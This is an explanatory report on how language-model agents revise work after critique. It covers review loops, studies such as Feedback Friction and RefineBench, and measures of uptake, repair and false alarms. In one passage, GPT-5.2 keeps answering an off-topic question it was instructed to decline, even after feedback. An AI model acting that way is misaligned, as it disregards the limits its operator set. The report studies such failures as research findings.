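# How AI Agents Use Critique When They Revise Their Work

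## What happens between a critique and a revised output?

In a review loop, someone drafts a piece of work, a reviewer reports what is wrong with it, and the work is revised. Editors, thesis supervisors and journal referees have long worked this way. Since about 2023, developers have built the same loop around large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Systems now use it to write proofs, research reports, scientific papers and computer code, often with no person involved in any round.

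An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as web search or code execution. A *reviewer* is the person or model that examines a draft and reports its defects. A *reviser* is the agent that produces the next attempt, usually the one that wrote the draft. Some papers call it the solver, executor, actor or scientist. A *critique* states what is wrong with a draft and may include advice on how to fix it.

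Mathematical agents show these roles clearly. Aletheia, a research agent, consists of a generator, a verifier and a reviser. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet released. Rethlas, another mathematical agent, runs a generator and a verifier in a loop, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares to one mathematician and a referee.

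### How the loop runs

The agent receives a task and writes a draft. The reviewer reads the task and the draft and writes a critique. The reviser then produces a new version, and a new check decides whether the loop ends or another critique begins. If *x* is the task, *y*ₜ the draft after *t* revisions and *c*ₜ the critique of that draft, one common version of the loop is:

*c*ₜ = Reviewer(*x*, *y*ₜ)

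*y*ₜ₊₁ = Reviser(*x*, *y*₀, *c*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

In the second line, the reviser receives every earlier draft and critique. This is a design choice, and other systems pass on only the latest ones or a summary. A critique that never enters the reviser's prompt (the text the model receives) cannot affect the revision.

The loop also needs a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds, a quality threshold or a passing grade. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) says that deployed systems usually run one or two critique passes, and warns that a loop without a stopping rule can over-edit the work or alternate between versions.

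*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates review within an attempt, before any outside verdict, from a retry after an outside grader has rejected the answer. A system can score well because its first submissions are good or because it recovers well from rejection, and the final score alone does not show which.

### One critique in two forms

Take an invented example. An agent has written a short report on cycling in a city. The draft puts the growth in bicycle trips between 2022 and 2024 at 40% and attributes it to new cycle lanes. As free prose, the critique might read:

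> This is a clear report, but the growth figure looks too high given the city's own numbers. I am also not convinced the lanes explain the increase, since fuel prices rose in the same years.

A *structured critique* divides the same content into separate items with set fields:

| Field | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Page 1, second paragraph | Page 2, last sentence |
| Defect | Growth figure of 40% is wrong | Draft treats the lanes as the proven cause |
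| Evidence | City table: 50,000 daily trips in 2022 and 60,000 in 2024, a rise of 20% | Fuel prices also rose, and the draft has no comparison with streets without new lanes |
| Requested change | Put 20% here and in the summary | Say that the rise followed the new lanes, and name fuel prices as another possible cause |

Both versions report the same two defects. With the prose version, the reviser has to find the sentences, work out the right figure and notice that the summary repeats the wrong one. The structured version already includes this information, and whoever checks the revision can use it as a checklist.

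Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, call feedback *specific* if it identifies concrete phrases to change, and *actionable* if it contains a concrete action that would probably improve the output. In their example, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and good feedback points to the loop and proposes the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2.

### Five steps at which a critique can fail

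For a critique to remove a defect without doing damage elsewhere, five things have to go right in order.

1. **The reviewer finds a real defect.** Reviewers miss defects, and they also report defects that are not there.
2. **The finding reaches the reviser intact.** Work often passes between agents through a message, summary, plan or note, a *handoff* at which details can drop out.
3. **The next attempt changes in response.** This is *uptake*, whether or not the change succeeds. If the critique arrives and nothing changes in response, the result is *neglect*.
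4. **The change removes the defect.** Only this counts as *repair*.
5. **The rest of the work survives.** The *break rate* is the share of previously satisfied requirements that a revision makes worse.

Yang and colleagues measure a shorter chain of detection, uptake and repair. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own instructions or code after a failure. It also separates the written diagnosis of a failure from its repair, because a diagnosis can name a cause even when the revision repairs nothing.

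Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, measured how often revisions address the feedback that prompted them. They gave 16 models up to five attempts at tasks from seven benchmark sets, with feedback after each failure. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged 842 revisions from four of those sets against the feedback that preceded them. The revision addressed all of the feedback in 44% of cases, some of it in 34%, and none in 22%. The exact shares deserve some caution because the judge was automated, but some failures to use feedback can be identified without a judge. On programming tasks, 48% of the retries by one model, Qwen3 Coder Flash, were identical to the attempt that had just failed.

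Other cases are harder to classify. In one of their tasks, an assistant that gives advice on side jobs has instructions to decline off-topic questions, and a user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered and received feedback that it should have declined. In each revision it kept arguing the point and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. Because the text changed every time, a program that compares drafts would record uptake. This is neglect in the sense used here, since nothing changed in response to the critique.

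In the same experiments, many revisions addressed all of the feedback but still failed at the fifth step, because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened mostly on tasks with several requirements at once, and less often in programming.

### A worked example

The following probabilities are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column tracks 1,000 defects through one round of review.

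| Step | Invented probability | Defects still on track |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds the defect | 85% | 850 |
| Finding reaches the reviser intact | 95% | 808 |
| Next attempt changes in response | 85% | 686 |
| Change removes the defect | 80% | 549 |
| Rest of the work survives | 90% | 494 |

The chance of a clean repair is the product of the five steps' success rates, 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.49. Each step succeeds at least 80% of the time, yet the loop cleanly repairs only about half of the defects. It removes about another 5.5% but causes damage elsewhere in the process.

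A perfect reviewer would raise the result only to 58%, because the other four steps can still fail. Guaranteeing uptake would have the same effect, since both steps start from 85%. A developer who sees only the final result cannot tell which of the two steps to work on.

A second round helps. If every remaining defect had the same chances as in the first round, the share repaired would rise from 55% to about 80%. The actual gain is probably smaller, because defects that survive a round are likely to be the harder ones. In the side-job example, GPT-5.2 failed the same requirement on all five attempts. The table also leaves out false alarms, which can lead a reviser to change something that was right.

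### Verifier feedback, critique and self-revision

Studies of revision often use the word "feedback" for quite different things, and much of the apparent disagreement among them comes from this.

*Verifier feedback* comes from checking the attempt against a standard of correctness, such as an answer key, a set of program tests or the marking scheme itself. It may indicate only that the attempt failed, or it may list the failed tests. A *critique from another model or a person* may contain information the reviser lacks, but it may also be wrong. In *self-revision*, which the research literature calls intrinsic self-correction, the model gets only a general instruction to improve its draft. It may write itself a critique first, but it gets no new information from outside.

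Many experiments mix the first two. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model write critiques for another while looking at the correct answer, and used a filter to keep the final answer out of the critiques. This set-up shows what a reviser can do with nearly perfect criticism, but gives little evidence of how well a reviewer without the answer key would perform.

Yen and colleagues gave models tasks that call for specialist knowledge and counted how many of the requirements failed by a model's first attempt were met by its best later attempt. With critiques from a model that could see the marking scheme, the later attempt met 73.8% of them. With critiques from a model that could not see it, the figure was 36.8%, compared with 36.5% for fresh attempts with no feedback. On these tasks, then, the ordinary critiques added essentially nothing to trying again. Without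 the no-feedback comparison, the experiment would have credited those critiques with fixing more than a third of the failed requirements.

Telling a reviser only that its output is wrong can be enough when it can find the error itself. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 percentage points higher when it learned only that its code had failed than when it made the same number of independent attempts. Two weaker models gained almost nothing from the same signal.

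Improvement after outside feedback is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise its own mistakes, a point that *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also makes. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested revision with and without outside feedback on the same 1,000 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points over five rounds of self-revision. When feedback in each round listed the checklist items that the answer had missed, most large models scored above 90% by the fifth round. The feedback came from the same checklist used for grading, so this result is close to an upper limit for what a reviewer could achieve.

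### From self-correction to the use of outside feedback

Self-Refine, one of two papers from March 2023 that made revision loops popular, has a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, including dialogue, code optimisation and writing acronyms. On mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics solutions was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong.

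In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) divided the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a third model that turns the score into a written lesson for the next try. They reported 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 had scored 80%. They also reported a gain of 20 points on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The feedback came from tests the system had written itself for the programming problems, and from comparing each answer with the correct one for the document questions.

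Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much of such gains remained without the answer key. In earlier experiments, the system had used the key to decide when to stop, so it never revised a correct answer. With the key, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on grade-school arithmetic problems. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer, and accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a test of common sense. The researchers attributed these declines to the inability of models at the time to judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

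Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction, and they identified producing the feedback as the bottleneck.

More recent results are mixed, and there is a simple arithmetical reason. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 models with publicly available weights and wrote the change in accuracy from self-revision as:

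change = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

Here *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy on the arithmetic problems, corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers, spoiled 19.1% of its right ones and gained 25.5 points overall. A model with the same two rates would lose accuracy if it started above roughly 65%, so self-revision can help a weak model and hurt a stronger one that is equally good at revising.

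Later work has found that revisers do not always use good outside critiques, so finding the error is not the only difficulty. Jiang and colleagues found that strong models often kept their errors despite accurate feedback, and Yang and colleagues found that the system with the more precise reviewer acted on correct critiques less often. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), larger reviewer models wrote critiques that a judge model rated higher, but the revisions did not reliably follow those critiques more closely or improve more.

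## Do models correct an answer when told exactly what is wrong?

When a reviser ignores a critique, the critique may be at fault. Jiang and colleagues designed Feedback Friction to rule this out as far as possible. The reviewer knew the correct answer and explained what had gone wrong after every failed attempt. A reviser that made full use of this feedback should have solved nearly every problem.

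### The Feedback Friction experiment

The researchers used nine sets of questions with definite answers. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams across many subjects. TriviaQA and PopQA contain factual questions. The last two sets are five-digit multiplications, one in decimal and one in base 16. The models revising the answers included Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons at length before answering), and three of Meta's Llama models.

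Each model had up to ten attempts at a question. After a wrong answer it received feedback and tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. Once it answered correctly, the loop ended. The accuracy is therefore a running total:

accuracy after attempt *t* = questions solved at any attempt up to *t* ÷ all questions

This figure can only rise, because a model never gets the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one, which is what lowered GPT-4's scores in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Part of any rise comes from having more tries.

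The feedback took three forms. *Binary feedback* was the message "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again." For *self-generated feedback*, the reviser's own model wrote a critique after seeing the correct answer and, where the question set included one, a worked solution. For *strong-model feedback*, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the critique from the same instructions and information. Self-generated feedback is very different from self-revision because the model had the correct answer when it wrote the critique.

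A critique could explain how to solve the problem but could not reveal the answer. A filter replaced the correct letter, the accepted spellings of a trivia answer or the final number with a "[masked]" tag. In the multiplication tasks, it also masked the partial products, because revealing them would have reduced the problem to addition.

### How much the feedback helped

Feedback removed most of the errors. Jiang and colleagues had Llama-3.3 answer each question 100 times without help and sorted the questions by its success rate. The table covers the hardest group, the questions it got right about 10 times or fewer.

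| Task | Questions in the group | Correct at first attempt | Correct after repeated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% |
| TriviaQA | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 | 5.0% | 73.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% |

The content of the feedback mattered too. The Llama models' accuracy rose from binary to self-generated feedback, and again from self-generated to strong-model feedback.

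Progress then levelled off. Even the best models stopped 15 to 25 percentage points short of their *target accuracy* on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Target accuracy is what a model would reach if it used all the available feedback, allowing for questions where the feedback was faulty.

To find out why Claude 3.7 never solved some questions, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the attempts and critiques. In most cases, o4-mini attributed the failure to *feedback resistance*, meaning that the reviser had not properly used the feedback. The share varied with the task and with whether extended thinking was on, from a low of 62.8% on MMLU-Pro to 100% on AIME in both modes. Faulty critiques accounted for most of the remaining cases. Two people labelled a sample of 50 errors from each task, and their labels matched o4-mini's 96% of the time.

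The researchers also tried two ways of getting the Llama 4 models unstuck. The first was to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is, by 0.15 at each attempt. This made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Adding a filter worked better. The model generated 25 answers, and a program discarded those whose final answer had already failed, then picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below target on every set tested. Some of the gain comes from elimination, since each option discarded from a four-option question improves the odds even if the model learns nothing from the critique.

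### Resistance or inability?

"Resistance" suggests that a model could use the feedback but doesn't. The experiment supports this interpretation much better on some tasks than on others.

The case is strongest on multiple-choice questions. GPQA offers four options, so a model that only crossed off each rejected letter would need at most four of its ten attempts. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, so ten attempts are enough there too. A model that is still wrong after ten attempts must have repeated a rejected letter or failed to choose a letter. Neither a lack of scientific knowledge nor masking explains that.

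On harder open problems, a model may understand the critique but lack the skill to act on it. One of the paper's examples asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama-4-Scout answered 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. The critique explained that the model had drawn the boundary wrongly and that the true boundary runs along the perpendicular bisectors between the centre and the corners. The model agreed, restated the point accurately and tried to use the bisectors, but it got the shape wrong in a new way and answered 1/4 again. In the terms used here, this is uptake without repair, because the reasoning changed in response to the critique but the answer was still wrong.

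The same gap between accepting feedback and correcting the answer appeared throughout. When the researchers asked models whether they understood the feedback, more than 95% of the replies were yes, and more than 96% expressed willingness to update. A reply that accepts the feedback is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the next attempt will be right.

Masking can also remove information the reviser needs. In the multiplication tasks, the critique sets out the steps of the calculation without the partial products, so the model still has to do the arithmetic it got wrong before. In a history question from MMLU, Llama-4-Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and chose wheat. The critique, which could not name the expected crop, credited the answer for mentioning the plant breeder Norman Borlaug and told the model to look for the crop that really came first,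 but never stated outright that wheat was wrong. The model kept its answer, and the paper presents this as a case of resistance. Borlaug's Mexican wheats came before the high-yield varieties of rice, so wheat is a defensible choice and the model may have had good grounds to keep it.

However, doubtful answer keys probably do not explain most of the failures. If they did, different models would fail on largely the same questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models left unsolved, all three failed on only two. In five-digit multiplication, all three failed on only one of 141 such problems.

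The size of the shortfall is also uncertain, partly because the target depends on o4-mini's labels. Suppose a model stops at 80%. If o4-mini attributes every remaining error to the reviser, the target is 100% and the shortfall is 20 points. If it attributes half of them to faulty feedback, the target is 90% and the shortfall is 10 points. AIME 2024 also has just 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15 to 25 points is about five to seven problems, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about seven points. The AIME result shows that strong models can keep failing hard problems after repeated help, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

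### Why RefineBench looks more encouraging

Lee and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in RefineBench, the 1,000-problem test of revision with and without outside feedback. About a third of its problems are mathematical, and the rest include bar exam essays and questions in the humanities and social sciences. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets them all.

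The table gives the share of problems passed by some of the 34 models. The third column gives results without feedback. For the fourth, the model received the complete checklist but was not told which items it had missed. For the last, each round of feedback named the missed items.

| Model | First attempt | Fifth attempt, no feedback | Fifth attempt, full checklist | Fifth attempt, missed items named |
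|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4% | 10.7% | not tested | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not tested | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 6.5% | 4.7% | not tested | 59.2% |

Lee and colleagues found that 11 of 34 models finished above 90% when told what was wrong with their answers. DeepSeek-R1 was the only open-weight model among the 11. Llama-4-Maverick still failed two in five problems after being told each time what was missing. These results are more uneven than the paper's description of proprietary and large open-weight models as near-perfect at this kind of revision.

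Claude 3.7 and the Llama 4 models appear in both studies, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole difference. The information in the feedback probably explains more of it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, naming the missed items raised the final score by 63.4 points over revision without feedback. Showing it the whole checklist, with no comment on its draft, accounted for 44.5 of those points, so most of the gain came from learning what the grader checked for. An essay can fail because the writer did not know that it had to discuss a certain legal doctrine, and one sentence of feedback can fix that. In Feedback Friction, the question already specified the task, and the model had to work out an answer that a filter removed from the feedback. Lee and colleagues applied no such filter, and they generated most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item could contain the missing content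 itself.

In another test, Lee and colleagues disclosed only half of the checklist items. Models fixed the disclosed items but made little progress on the rest. This fits the earlier finding that models struggle to find their own errors. A reviser is therefore unlikely to fix problems that the review leaves out.

The two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. RefineBench described results with a small shortfall as near-perfect, while Feedback Friction described a similar shortfall as friction. Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed 6.7% of RefineBench problems at the fifth attempt, about the same as the best models' shortfall on GPQA in Feedback Friction.

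*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) covers ordinary requests, where nobody has a checklist or an answer key. On 1,000 natural examples, a large model resolved the user's complaint 70% of the time when it revised without seeing the complaint, and 89% of the time when it saw the complaint. A small model gained more from the feedback, going from 26% to 53%, but still left nearly half of the complaints unresolved.

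### Possible causes

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the errors that remained after feedback and found little support for most of them. Llama-3.3 was no more likely to keep a wrong answer about famous people and places than about obscure ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Errors on longer problems were not harder to correct either. Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it started lower. Different models kept failing on different questions, so the questions themselves did not seem to be the cause.

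**Confidence.** The explanation that did find support was the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped identical final answers together and calculated the *semantic entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability of answer *i*. The entropy *H* is zero if all 50 samples agree, and it grows as the answers spread out. The share of initial errors that feedback removed, (final accuracy − initial accuracy) ÷ (1 − initial accuracy), was close to zero where entropy was lowest and reached 0.4 to 0.8 where entropy was higher.

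The link between low entropy and resistance to feedback is partly built into the method. The researchers drew the samples after the model had seen its previous answer and the critique. A model that then gives the same wrong answer 50 times has already failed to respond to the critique, so low entropy may describe the resistance more than it explains it. The researchers also measured confidence before any feedback, using the probability the model assigned to the words of its first answer, and this measure predicted improvement poorly.

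It is also sometimes useful for a model to keep its answer when criticised. Feedback Friction criticised only wrong answers, so keeping an answer could never help in that experiment. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told chemistry models that all their answers were wrong, including the correct ones. The models gave up 22% to 32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones.

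**Copying.** A model revising an answer usually has the failed attempt in its prompt, and language models tend to repeat text that appears there. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six small models that called software tools or repaired programs. In a choice among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the action and its error message were added to the prompt.

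To separate the two possible influences, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the action had worked. This splits the change into two parts:

change in log-probability of repeating = effect of the action's wording + effect of learning that it failed

The wording accounted for 83% of the total. Learning about the failure had a small effect, which increased repetition in one setting and reduced it in the other. An explicit instruction not to repeat the action did not help. Replacing the failed action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

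The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama-3.3, so the result may not apply to the larger model. But the prompt in Feedback Friction contained every earlier wrong answer, and copying would explain why filtering out repeated answers helped. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) offers some indirect support for this explanation. On logic puzzles with feedback on every wrong cell, models reached the solution considerably faster when the correction went into their previous answer than when it came in a new message.

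**Blindness to their own errors.** Models may also treat a mistake differently depending on whose it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained the error (that 1 + 1 is 3, for instance) and the model replied. In the other, the error stood at the start of the model's own reply and the model continued from there. He defined the *blind spot* as:

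blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

A blind spot of 0% means that the model does equally well in both positions, and 100% means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average across 14 open-weight models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%. The models often had the knowledge to fix the error but did not use it. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 worked examples, many of which included corrections, cut it by 76.0%.

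Tsui planted these errors, so the 64.5% does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The formula is uninformative for natural mistakes that a model left uncorrected, because the model's accuracy in its own reply is then zero by definition. Tsui instead showed models such mistakes again as someone else's, and they caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting the rest as someone else's was not enough, and the models may have lacked the knowledge to correct them.

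The blind spot does not explain Feedback Friction well, though it is a plausible reason for weak self-revision. An outside critique already points to the error, so the reviser does not have to notice it. Jiang and colleagues also put the earlier attempts inside the new prompt, which is closer to Tsui's tests with the error in the user's message than to those with the error in the model's own reply. Reasoning models also failed to correct some answers, even though they have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, for example, left some AIME problems unsolved after ten attempts.

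**Self-preference.** A model might also reject a correction because it prefers its own writing. Good evidence shows that models have this bias when they act as judges. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) studied cases where a judge's bias towards its own answer was harmful, and found that the bias was stronger when the judge was better at recognising the answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63).

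Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether self-preference bias extends to revision. They collected 85 drafts that violated a simple instruction, such as to write entirely in capitals or to include a certain word. For each draft they prepared one small edit, and a program confirmed that it fixed the fault and broke nothing else the program could check. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A different model, which saw the draft with no mention of its author, also accepted or rejected the edit.

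Authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that authors defended their own work. When authors rejected an edit, they nearly always named a flaw in it. One objected that the edit spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the program could not check. Only one of 39 rejections was based on a preference for the original.

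This is decent evidence against self-preference as a major cause, but the outside models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, and the strict ones could have hidden a modest bias in the models that wrote the text. Guey and Bougault do not exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They tested whether mid-tier models would accept small, finished mechanical edits, which is easier than writing the edits. Models may well resist changes to their own arguments or style more strongly, but nobody appears to have tested that in this way.

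### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Feedback Friction on models released in 2026. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 date from early 2025 and are now several generations old, so the exact shortfalls may not hold for current systems.

In the closest later experiments, all the models still left many problems unsolved after feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models several rounds of feedback from a teacher model that had the solution but revealed it in only 0.3% of cases. Larger models improved more, and GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

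*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) paired different student and teacher models on four kinds of reasoning task and compared the results with retrying without feedback. Students improved only slightly more with their own feedback than by retrying, but substantially more with feedback from the best outside teachers. The choice of student still explained much more of the variation in improvement than the choice of teacher. This supports Feedback Friction's main claim that the reviser can limit progress even when the critique is good.

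Yen and colleagues studied the most recent models for which comparable results are available, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with the study's best critiques, which came from a model that could see the marking scheme, revisions left about a quarter of the failed requirements unmet. Some of these remaining failures may be due to unclear or incomplete critiques rather than the revising model.

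## Does a more accurate reviewer lead to better revisions?

The experiments so far suggest that installing a better reviewer often won't do much to improve a disappointing review loop. A correct warning is only useful if the system acts on it, and some systems rarely do.

In the writing experiments in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, a judge model preferred the critiques of larger reviewers, but those critiques hardly improved the revisions. In some pairings of reviewer and reviser, the reviser even followed the larger model's critiques less faithfully. Using a larger reviser with the same critiques made the revisions both better and more faithful to the critique. Because writing has no answer key, a "better" critique here was only one that the judge preferred. In mathematics, a grader can check whether the reviewer was right.

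### Four ways to organise the work

In Precise but Uncoupled, Yang and colleagues used 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH 2, a collection with ten levels of difficulty. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b played every role, including the grader that compared submitted answers with the answer key.

The researchers compared four procedures. In the simplest, one agent submitted one answer. In the second, an agent could submit up to three answers, and after each rejection it received a hint that did not reveal the correct answer.

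The third procedure was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, an executor worked out an answer, and a reviewer either approved it or sent it back with a diagnosis. It had two such rounds before each submission and allowed up to three submissions.

The fourth was a discussion among three agents of equal standing. A poll of their confidence decided who spoke. Once the group had a candidate answer, each member could approve it, reject it or propose a replacement. The group could submit an answer only if all three agents approved it.

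In the pipeline, the executor received the critique as a separate block of advice in its prompt and could keep its answer. In the group, everyone read the critique as part of the discussion, and a single objection could block the submission.

| Procedure | Right at first submission | Right in the end | Average tokens per problem | Average calls to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
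| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Group discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

Tokens are the word fragments a model processes, and they largely determine the cost. The group used about 13 times as many as the single agent with retries. Yang and colleagues did not test the single agent with that many tokens, so we cannot tell from the table whether spending them on review works better than spending them on further attempts. On the two easiest levels, working together added at most about two points. On levels 6 to 9, the pipeline scored about 10 to 16 points higher than the single agent with retries, and the group scored about 14 to 20 points higher.

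### A precise reviewer with little influence

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, but the group was much more likely to change its answer after a correct warning. The next table shows what each rate is based on. A *correct warning* is a request to revise an answer that the grader judged wrong, and a *false alarm* is a request to revise one it judged right.

| Measure | Cases counted | Out of | Pipeline | Group |
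|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct warnings | All warnings | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Recall | Wrong answers that drew a warning | All wrong answers reviewed | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Neglect rate | Same wrong answer at the end of internal review | All cases with a wrong first answer | 48.8% | 26.2% |
| Coupling rate | Next answer differs from the criticised one | Correct warnings | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | Answer right after review | Correct warnings | 5.1% | 28.6% |
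| Resistance to false alarms | Answer still right after review | False alarms | 92.1% | 70.8% |

The coupling rate measures how often a system changes its answer after a correct warning. The pipeline did so after 1,766 of 5,253 correct warnings (34%), and the group after 4,876 of 5,214 (94%).

The paper's neglect rate is broader than neglect as this report defines it. One of the paper's definitions limits the rate to wrong answers that the reviewer had flagged, but the formula divides by all wrong first answers. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of wrong answers, so the executor had no critique to neglect in those cases.

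A warning could also be graded correct even if it misdiagnosed the error, because the grader checked only whether the answer was wrong. An executor that kept its answer after such a warning may have had good reason to reject the critique.

Even when the pipeline did change a wrong answer after a correct warning, the new answer was right only 15.1% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the group. The repair rate is the product of the two steps:

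repair rate = coupling rate × success rate of the changes

Multiplying uptake by the success rate of the changes gives a repair rate of 0.336 × 0.151 ≈ 0.051 for the pipeline and 0.935 × 0.306 ≈ 0.286 for the group. The group's uptake was 2.8 times as high, and its changes were twice as likely to succeed. If the pipeline had matched the group's uptake without making better changes, its repair rate would have reached only about 0.14.

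The group's responsiveness was a disadvantage when the reviewer was wrong. The group changed a right answer after 64.8% of false alarms, compared with 19.9% in the pipeline. Some of those changes did no lasting damage, but a right answer still ended up wrong after 29.2% of the group's false alarms, compared with 7.9% of the pipeline's.

The benefits and harms can be combined. If *P* is the reviewer's precision, *r* the repair rate after correct warnings and *h* the share of false alarms that spoil a right answer, then:

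net gain per warning = *P* × *r* − (1 − *P*) × *h*

By this calculation, 100 warnings produced about 3.3 additional right answers in the pipeline and 8.0 in the group. If the pipeline's reviewer never raised a false alarm, the pipeline's figure would rise only to 5.1. If the group had a reviewer as precise as the pipeline's, and the other rates stayed the same, the group's figure would rise to about 20.6. Greater precision therefore adds many more right answers in a system that acts on its warnings.

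### How much does uptake explain?

The group's higher uptake may not explain its higher accuracy, because the two systems differed in many other ways. Yang and colleagues present the comparison as evidence about whole designs.

The group's rules make a high coupling rate likely because a member who rejects an answer can propose a replacement, which becomes the group's answer for the next vote. In the pipeline, the reviewer depends on another agent to make the change.

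In one published transcript, for example, a group had to find every number that could remain after repeatedly pairing the numbers from 1 to 1,024 and replacing each pair with its difference. The group's first answer included 1,024. One member proposed ending the list at 1,022, and the others approved. That member had already given the right list in the opening poll, so its critique repeated a solution it had found independently. Three solvers have more chances to find the answer than one, regardless of how well they respond to criticism.

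One transcript from the pipeline is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The problem asked for the largest starting value at which a certain sequence stays bounded. The executor answered 1, and the correct answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰. The reviewer criticised the reasoning twice, the second time proposing √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), which is slightly too small. The system still submitted 1. Yang and colleagues present this as a correct critique that had no effect.

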